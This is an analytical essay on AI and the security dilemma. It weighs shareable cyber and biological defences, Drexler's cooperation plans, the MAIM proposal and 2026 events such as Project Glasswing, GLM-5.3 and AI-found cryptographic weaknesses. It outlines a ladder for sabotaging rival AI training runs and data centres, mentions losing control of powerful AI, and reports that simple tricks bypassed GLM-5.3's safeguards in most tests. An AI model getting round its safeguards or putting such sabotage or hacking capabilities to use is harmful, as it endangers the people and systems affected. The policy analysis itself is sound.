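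Jervis's theory would predict the Soviet reaction, but fear may not fully explain it. The security dilemma is a problem for states that would be content to keep what they have, and Stalin was extending Soviet control over eastern Europe. He might have wanted a bomb even if the American one had seemed harmless.

The dilemma eased once each side had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Jervis considers this equivalent to a strong defence, because neither side could gain by striking first. But the Soviet Union had to build its own bombs to reach that position. A rival in AI might have less need to copy the leader's most dangerous systems if the leader could give it working defences.

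### Defences that a leader can give away

Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that keeps an enemy out of a country's territory but cannot enter the enemy's. His examples include fortifications, warning systems and Russia's unusually wide railway tracks, which made it harder for an invader to use its own trains. Similarly, a software patch closes a hole in the defender's computer without giving the defender a way into anyone else's. Verified software is an even better example, because a rival can check the mathematical proof of its security without trusting the developer.

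Disease detection can help both sides too. AI could search the genetic material in sewage for an unfamiliar virus and warn hospitals before many people became ill. If China detected an outbreak a week earlier with American help, Americans would also have an extra week to prepare.

A leader in AI can share cyber defences without giving up its own, because copying a patch costs almost nothing. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A country whose hospitals and power stations could survive a cyberattack would have less reason to respond to every ambiguous sign of danger.

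### Drexler's plan to change course late

Drexler applies Jervis's theory to AI in *Coercive Cooperation*. He argues that AI could move the great powers from the most dangerous of the four worlds to the safest by helping them design and build defences on an enormous scale, along with verification systems that distinguish those defences from offensive forces.

He illustrates the choice with invented payoffs. If both countries pursue shared security, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each might gain 100 or lose 100. A country with a chance *p* of winning that race could expect *200p − 100*, so racing would be better than shared security only if its chance of winning were above 97.5 per cent.

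Drexler thinks countries race anyway because their officials do not believe shared security is technically possible. His own numbers suggest another reason, which is the fear of being cheated. A country that cheated while its rival cooperated would get 100 instead of 95, and the rival would lose 100. The temptation to cheat is small, and even a 6 per cent chance of discovery would outweigh it if discovery returned both countries to an even race worth 0 on average. But each country would lose far more by being cheated than it would gain by cheating, so both would still need verification.

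Drexler uses "coercive cooperation" to mean pressing a rival to accept an arrangement that would benefit it too. He prefers warnings to threats, following the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between them. A threat is a promise to punish someone, who may not believe it, while a warning describes what is likely to happen anyway, such as an arms race that could destroy both countries.

Drexler also suggests that a rival might reveal hostile intentions by refusing shared security after understanding that it was possible. That inference would be risky because a peaceful country might refuse out of fear of the inspections. Americans who saw only hostility in the Soviet objections of 1946 would have missed the real military risk the Soviets faced in letting inspectors survey their country.

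In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes that governments continue competing roughly as they do now while experts study defensive systems and talk unofficially to their counterparts in rival countries. Once AI could design and build complex systems quickly, and the dangers of racing had become harder to ignore, governments could use the resulting plans to "pivot" to shared defence. Arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies might resist this less than they would resist disarmament, because they would have new work to do.

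This approach is more realistic than expecting rivals to trust each other immediately, but it leaves the hardest step until late in the race. By then a cheating country could build weapons quickly, leaving inspectors less time to catch it. The agencies whose work made the change politically easier would also have the skills to reverse it.

### When a defence helps an attacker

Someone who uses an AI model to find software flaws can report them or exploit them. Jervis observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and a secret flaw is a weapon of this kind. A foreign government that saw thousands of chips being used to search for flaws could not tell whether their owner planned to report the flaws or exploit them.

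Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure for another reason, which they call patch lag. Some power and water systems cannot stop long enough for engineers to install repairs, and others run old software whose developer has gone out of business. Publishing a repair can even help attackers, who can study it to find the original flaw and then look for machines that still have it.

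A defence that works perfectly can also threaten a rival, as the disputes over missile defence showed. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that anti-missile systems would speed up the arms race. Kosygin found this absurd, because the systems were meant to save lives. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited anti-missile systems.

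The treaty made sense because a missile shield too weak to stop an all-out attack could still stop retaliation after a first strike. Suppose one country has 100 nuclear missiles and its rival can intercept 40. If the country launches all 100, 60 get through, which should be enough to deter the rival from provoking it. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 70 missiles on the ground, it can intercept the remaining 30.

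The effect of a defence therefore depends on what it protects. Jervis notes that some supporters of arms control opposed missile defences around cities, which make a state freer to attack. The same people favoured defences around missile bases, which help a state retaliate and so discourage both sides from striking first.

President Reagan tried to reassure the Soviet Union by offering to share the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against nuclear missiles. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share milking machines. The shield did not exist, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Americans never managed to build an impenetrable one. But the prospect of it was enough to obstruct an agreement, and Reagan's promise to share it did not help.

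AI could revive this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that it might locate nuclear submarines, find mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defenses enough to stop retaliation. A government might honestly describe all three as defensive. Better software security could have a similar but weaker effect, since a country with well-protected networks could attack another's with less fear of a cyberattack in return.

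A vaccine could also worry a rival if only one country had it. A government that secretly vaccinated its people against a dangerous virus might be preparing for an outbreak or planning to cause one. Sharing the vaccine would remove much of the suspicion, because the government would then gain less by releasing the virus.

Good intentions are not enough to avoid the security dilemma, because leaders cannot bind their successors. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes a disagreement about whether a state's choice of arms can reveal its intentions. Defensive realists, who think states mainly seek security, believe it can, while offensive realists think an aggressor has too much reason to disguise its aims. An AI leader that shares a few patches while keeping its best hacking model secret would give offensive realists plenty of reason to suspect its aims.

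### What happens when both sides invest more

AI will probably make it cheaper for both attackers and defenders to find software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that this could help attackers at first and defenders later. Their model counts the flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has missed:

*expected secret flaws = A × (N − D) / N*

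*N* is the total number of flaws, *A* is the number the attacker finds and *D* is the number the defender finds. Neither can find more than *N*. The model assumes that their discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the defender fixes whatever it finds. For a program with 100 flaws, equal effort on both sides gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
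|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws. After that, the defender finds so many that fewer and fewer remain useful to the attacker. If both sides use similar AI models, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

Slow patching can undo most of this benefit. If each side finds 90 of a program's 100 flaws but the defender repairs only 45, the attacker will have about 50 it can use instead of 9. Even thorough repairs may not be enough if the attacker needs only one way in. In a program with 1,000 flaws, if both sides find 99 per cent of them and the defender repairs all it finds, the attacker can still use about ten. Developers also keep adding new flaws.

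Missile defence probably gets no easier as both sides expand. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a different formula for it:

*expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)*

Here *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* is the number of interceptors, *P* is the chance that one interceptor destroys its target, and *Q* is the chance that an unintercepted missile hits. If *P* is 0.5, *Q* is 1, and there are two interceptors for each missile, 10 missiles produce 2.5 hits on average and 100 produce 25. Unlike software defenders, who can eventually fix every flaw, missile defenders probably cannot deploy enough interceptors to block every route.

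Drexler answers that countries could agree to build far more defences than offensive weapons and verify the result. He dislikes the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" because it assumes that both sides build roughly equal amounts for attack and defence. In the missile example, ten interceptors for each of the 100 missiles would reduce the expected hits to about 0.1, if the interceptors failed independently. But a country that built 1,000 interceptors without an agreement would seem to be trying to escape retaliation, so countries would have to change their numbers of missiles and interceptors together, under inspection.

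A partial improvement in defence may not make states better off either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. A large advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be short and relatively small. A middling advantage for attack is worst, because states need large forces to deter each other and any wars are large. Defensive AI that only reduces a large attack advantage to a middling one could therefore leave states worse off.

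### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that doubts the leader's intentions may try to stop it from building its best AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of nuclear retaliation made a first strike suicidal. If a country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, or risked losing control of a very powerful system, its rivals would sabotage the project.

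They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies break into a developer's communications and devices.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage a training run, perhaps by corrupting its data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Armed forces attack the data centre or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

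Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists because data centres are so hard to protect. Burying a data centre might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to agree not to fortify AI data centres, much as the missile treaty limited defences around cities. They also recommend keeping large data centres away from cities and using inspections to identify dangerous projects, so that ordinary AI services do not become targets. They see this standoff as a temporary arrangement until states have better ways to develop powerful AI safely.

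Critics doubt that governments could recognise the right moment to act. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake once it has happened, but an AI project may become dangerous gradually and out of sight. A rival could attack a harmless project or wait until sabotage was useless. Sabotage may also delay a project by only a few months, because the developer can keep copies of the weights and its researchers still know their methods. Katzke and Futerman warn that a country falling behind might convince itself that it could attack data centres without starting a wider war.

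The comparison with nuclear deterrence has another weakness. Nuclear deterrence became more stable when each side had missiles that could survive a first strike, but MAIM depends on data centres remaining vulnerable, which gives a frightened country a reason to attack early. The data centres resemble the vulnerable bombers of the 1950s, which Jervis considered dangerous. The incentive to strike first should be weaker than it was then, though still present, because the victim of an attack on a data centre would keep its nuclear weapons and could attack the other side's data centres in return.

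MAIM also conflicts with the defensive use of AI. If an American model repaired every security flaw in the data centres where it ran, Chinese hackers could no longer spy on them or quietly disrupt a training run, so China would have to choose between doing nothing and using force. A rival could therefore see a patch to a frontier data centre as protecting an attempt at domination, even though the same patch would threaten nobody in a hospital.

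### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman agree that rivals might attack a project that threatened to leave them helpless, but draw a different conclusion. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that winning would give the United States a decisive military advantage and that other governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then show how dangerous the race would be if they were true.

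If superintelligence could defeat nuclear powers, those powers would have good reason to stop another country from getting it. An American project could avoid provoking them only if they did not understand the danger, if the project stayed secret, or if they thought they could win the race themselves. Their not understanding the danger would contradict the argument for racing, and such a large project is unlikely to stay secret. If they thought they could win, the race would be close, leaving little time for safety. The United States may also lose its lead if China can steal the work, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

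Winning the AI race might not make a country safe either. A system strong enough to defeat other countries' armed forces would be extremely dangerous to its own country if people lost control of it, and a rapid race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Even if people kept control, the few in charge could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so imperfect verification might be enough to sustain restraint.

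The result depends heavily on what happens to a country that holds back alone. If its payoff were -100 instead of 0, it would need to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival would also hold back. Katzke and Futerman would reply that racing could be just as disastrous, through war or loss of control. If so, the required confidence falls almost to zero, because racing offers no protection. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous a race would be compared with being left behind.

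Katzke and Futerman's argument does not rule out more modest defensive AI services, which need not give anyone a decisive military advantage. But a leader that said it needed superintelligence to build good defences would first have to win the dangerous race they describe. Its rivals would have to judge it by the model it was training, long before they received any of the promised protection.

### Services that could escape the dilemma

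Whether a service escapes the security dilemma depends on what it protects and who controls it, as well as on what it does:

| Service | How it could help an attacker | What would make it safer for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs for shared civilian software | They reveal flaws in machines that have not installed them | Both sides receive the repairs before publication |
| Verified software | Very little | The developer publishes the code and proof |
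| Disease detection | Very little | Countries share warnings and samples |
| Vaccines | They could protect the attacker's own people | Countries share the designs and the means to make them |
| AI that finds software flaws | Its user could keep the flaws secret and exploit them | The user reports the flaws and accepts checks |
| Protection for frontier data centres | It could shield a bid for domination | Inspectors can check what the data centres are doing |
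| Missile defence and submarine tracking | They could prevent retaliation | A treaty limits them on both sides |

The first three come closest to Jervis's safest world, and a leader could start sharing them without a treaty. It would still have to share them early enough to be useful. If American companies got a fix a month before Chinese ones, China would spend that month exposed to a flaw that the US government might already know about.

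Limits on use are harder to promise. The US government has a formal process for deciding which software flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying or military operations. Since 2021 China has required technology suppliers to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Each government can reasonably suspect that the other's hackers see some flaws before the public does. A leader that wanted others to trust its flaw-finding AI would have to report what it found in civilian software, including those flaws its own spies wanted to keep.

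A rival could partly check whether the leader is disclosing the flaws its model finds by searching for flaws itself. Suppose Chinese researchers found 50 flaws in a program that an American model had examined, and the Americans had already reported 45 of them. That would suggest that the Americans were disclosing most of what they found. But they could still be hiding flaws that only their model was good enough to find, so China would also want sealed inspections of the model's records. Until such inspections exist, a rival will accept finished repairs more readily than a promise about how the leader uses the model that produced them.

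## Putting defences in place before rivals catch up

A leader can share repairs only if people finish them in time. They have to complete every step before a rival can attack with an equally good model:

*time to find + time to check + time to fix + time to install < lead*

Defenders have from the time the leader's model can first find a flaw until a rival's model can find and exploit it to install a repair. A model that finds flaws a hundred times as fast therefore helps little if repairs take a year to install. Cyber defence in 2026 is the closest thing to a real test of whether defences can be in place before rivals catch up, because one company held back a model so that defenders could use it first.

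### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. In Anthropic's own tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic thought no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from using such a model for attacks.

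Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organisations whose software many others depend on, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The first included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October it had merged Glasswing with a similar programme for security professionals and set up three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

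The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. The library's maintainers have since fixed it.

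### More flaws than people can fix

Open-source projects depend on maintainers, often volunteers, who decide what goes into the code. Anthropic reports flaws to them privately and publishes running totals on a dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
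| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix released | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore released fixes for about 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

A lower figure comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. Its researcher Patrick Garrity used the public ledger attached to the dashboard, which gives the status of each finding. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the 7,349 entries. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Of the remaining 5,276, it listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 as reported but not fixed, and had yet to report 193. The share fixed is

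*217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3 per cent*

Poireault also compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which gives about 0.6 per cent, but nobody has checked most of those candidates.

Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's count with the dashboard and found that the ledger's "fixed" label misses many repairs. The dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Neither figure covers what Glasswing partners repair in their own products. Other companies used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A company can fix its own code quickly because it does not have to wait for an overworked volunteer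 to read a report.

Many of the open-source reports were also recent. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, or 6 per cent. The share roughly doubled by November. But over those 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

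The checking is slow because people have to do it. Outside firms had examined only 17 per cent of the candidates by November. Anthropic calls itself "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them, so the maintainers do the checking instead.

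Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The outside firms confirm 94 per cent of the findings they check, but they count a flaw as real even if somebody has already reported it or a maintainer sees no need to fix it.

AI can write repairs too, but not yet reliably enough for maintainers to skip reviewing them by hand. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws under varying conditions. The models rarely closed every route to a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six difficult cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

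After that, users still have to install the fix. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, flaws that attackers exploit typically take three months to patch.

Microsoft, which has far more engineers than a volunteer project, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026. That was more than in any earlier full year, and Microsoft credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft's customers then had to test and install the equivalent of 45 fixes a day.

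Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide by mid-November, over twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but at that rate, doubling the total also doubles the number exploited, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

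Garrity thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and finds that attackers have exploited only two. That is a fair objection to the launch publicity. It is weaker evidence about whether the programme worked, because the rate of exploitation would also be low if the fixes had arrived first.

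### How quickly attackers caught up

Governments and companies both expected the defenders' advantage to be short-lived. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (reported in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences (summarised in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

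Britain's AI Security Institute tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on the institute's small, weakly defended network. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was well behind on this test, though it was close to the American models on many general tests. The institute and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American model. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

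The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. At worst, an attacker can use such a flaw to run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best models did so with 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Defenders who relied on that comparison would have thought they had more time than they did. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, warned that its new GLM-5.3 was so good at exploiting flaws that it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks. In one comparison in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

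*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But Zhipu's own warning and an assessment by the US government's CAISI also suggest that the model is dangerous.

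If Z.ai kept to its timetable, the weights became public about 143 days after Glasswing began. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, and the first open-weight one came less than three months after that forecast.

Defenders did not finish in time for most of the open-source flaws, though companies that promptly repaired their own code probably did. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Adding Moody's three months for installation gives about 104 days, which leaves 39 to find and check the flaw. A flaw reported straight to a willing maintainer could have been fixed by the deadline. But the two-week average leaves out slow repairs, because it covers only flaws fixed within weeks of the launch. Most candidate flaws were also still waiting to be checked when GLM-5.3 appeared.

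Missing the deadline has not yet led to disaster. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. By the end of the month he was less confident. Lambert discusses "Black October" in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), describing how a wave of critical flaws found in widely used software strained the teams that respond to attacks. Public evidence may also lag behind events, since victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

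The leading developers' models have meanwhile advanced. OpenAI judged in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and at first limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

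The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company would be harder to attack. But if open-weight models keep trailing in hacking by the four to seven months that UK AISI measured, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

AI can also find weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another that worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them safely. HAWK was an ideal case for defenders because they learned of its weakness before they had installed it.

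On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in algorithms that already protect the internet. Each company had found some while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) describes no immediate threat to the public and excludes the newer American post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, from the affected algorithms. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

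Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is normally easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. Chinese officials have not seen the method, so they, like other outsiders, have to rely on assurances such as Britain's.

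Replacing a weak encryption algorithm takes longer than fixing a faulty program, because the software at both ends of a connection has to switch to the new algorithm. Two of the world's most capable software companies have given themselves up to seven months to switch, about as long as the lead over open-weight models. Hospitals and small banks will probably need longer. Switching also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded, which may become readable later.

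Defenders were lucky that a replacement already existed. The US standards agency, NIST, had published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024 to guard against quantum computers rather than AI. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already changing its cryptographic algorithms.

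The new standards may not be permanent either. In late November Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems related to the mathematics behind some of them. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises people to switch to the new standards.

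According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the NSA asked both companies to stop the research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement, the companies announced restricted access to the findings and more safeguards on their models, but no pause.

Two companies had found weaknesses separately, and foreign developers are only months behind, so others could soon find the weaknesses even if research paused. Otherwise a pause would help, because each discovery that leaks gives attackers a head start. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argues against slowing the research, but supports careful disclosure. Other governments may also suspect the NSA's motives, since it breaks codes as well as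 protecting them.

### What lasts after the lead has gone

Restricting access to a model protects people only until someone else builds a similar one. Companies can make misuse harder, but Leicht observes that they can usually offer governments only "probabilistic and time-limited" assurances.

An installed fix keeps working however good the rival's model becomes, because the flaw is no longer there to find. Developers will add new flaws, but they can also remove whole classes of them. Well over half of the catalogued flaws that Anthropic had published by November were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. Some programming languages prevent nearly all such errors. Anthropic says Mythos Preview could help rewrite old software in these languages, and doing so would probably protect the software for longer than any number of individual patches.

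Standards can also last if people revise them. The software industry has usually given maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, assuming that nobody else would find it in the meantime. That assumption is failing. The ledger contained two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 two months later, although a change in how Anthropic sorts its findings could explain part of the increase.

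From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others before it publishes them, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Shorter deadlines may push maintainers to act before an attacker finds the flaw independently, but they may also mean that Anthropic publishes more flaws before anyone has fixed them. The company plans to include a patch with its reports where it can, and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them a large batch.

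Shared institutions matter because someone has to keep scanning and checking the findings. The outside firms that check Anthropic's findings could do the same for another developer, and a scanning service could switch to whichever model was best that year. But Anthropic currently engages the firms and runs the scanner, so the checking and scanning could both stop if its priorities changed. Public money or an industry fund would make them more likely to continue.

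The ledger could be useful to a rival government. Before telling a maintainer about a flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash of the details, which does not reveal them. When it later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash, confirm when Anthropic committed to the finding, and see how long it waited to disclose it. But outsiders cannot use the ledger to learn of flaws that Anthropic never listed, and a foreign government would worry about those most.

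### Biology, physical defences and treaties

Glasswing had an unusually easy start because the leader could search for flaws without asking permission, and copying a repair cost almost nothing. Other defences lack one or both of these advantages.

Industrial control systems, which run facilities such as power stations and water plants, already fit the pattern less well. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic started a programme with 11 firms in October to bring Claude to the people who defend these systems. But Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure cannot always be fixed within its new deadlines. This is the patch lag that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and better AI does not shorten it when a patch has to wait for a plant's next shutdown.

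In biology, nearly all the time goes into the steps after design. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, and in the autumn of 2021 about half the world's people still had not had a first dose of any Covid vaccine. An AI that designed the vaccine in a minute would have saved two days. A leader a few months ahead would therefore gain more from preparing factories, trial sites and stocks of protective equipment beforehand than from a better design model. Disease detection is closer to software because laboratories can share a new test method as a file, but people still have to collect the samples.

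Physical defences take even longer to put in place. AI could help design a better interceptor or a power grid that is harder to knock out, but factories have to build the parts and crews have to install them. Drexler expects AI to speed up production as well. Until it does, a leader that started building defences only after pulling ahead would probably not have finished when its rival caught up.

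A treaty needs the rival's consent, however much work the leader does. Glasswing still offers a practical lesson for verifying one. Anthropic had far too few people to check the thousands of flaws its model could find, and a government verifying an AI agreement could likewise run short of trained inspectors.

An agreement could also give defenders more time. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer accepts the need for some caution before releasing a model that is good at hacking. Two weeks is about as long as a maintainer needs to write one patch. If the American and Chinese governments both required developers to give trusted defenders in each country three months with such a model before publishing its weights, many more users would also have time to install the patches. Each government would have to trust the other's defenders with the model.
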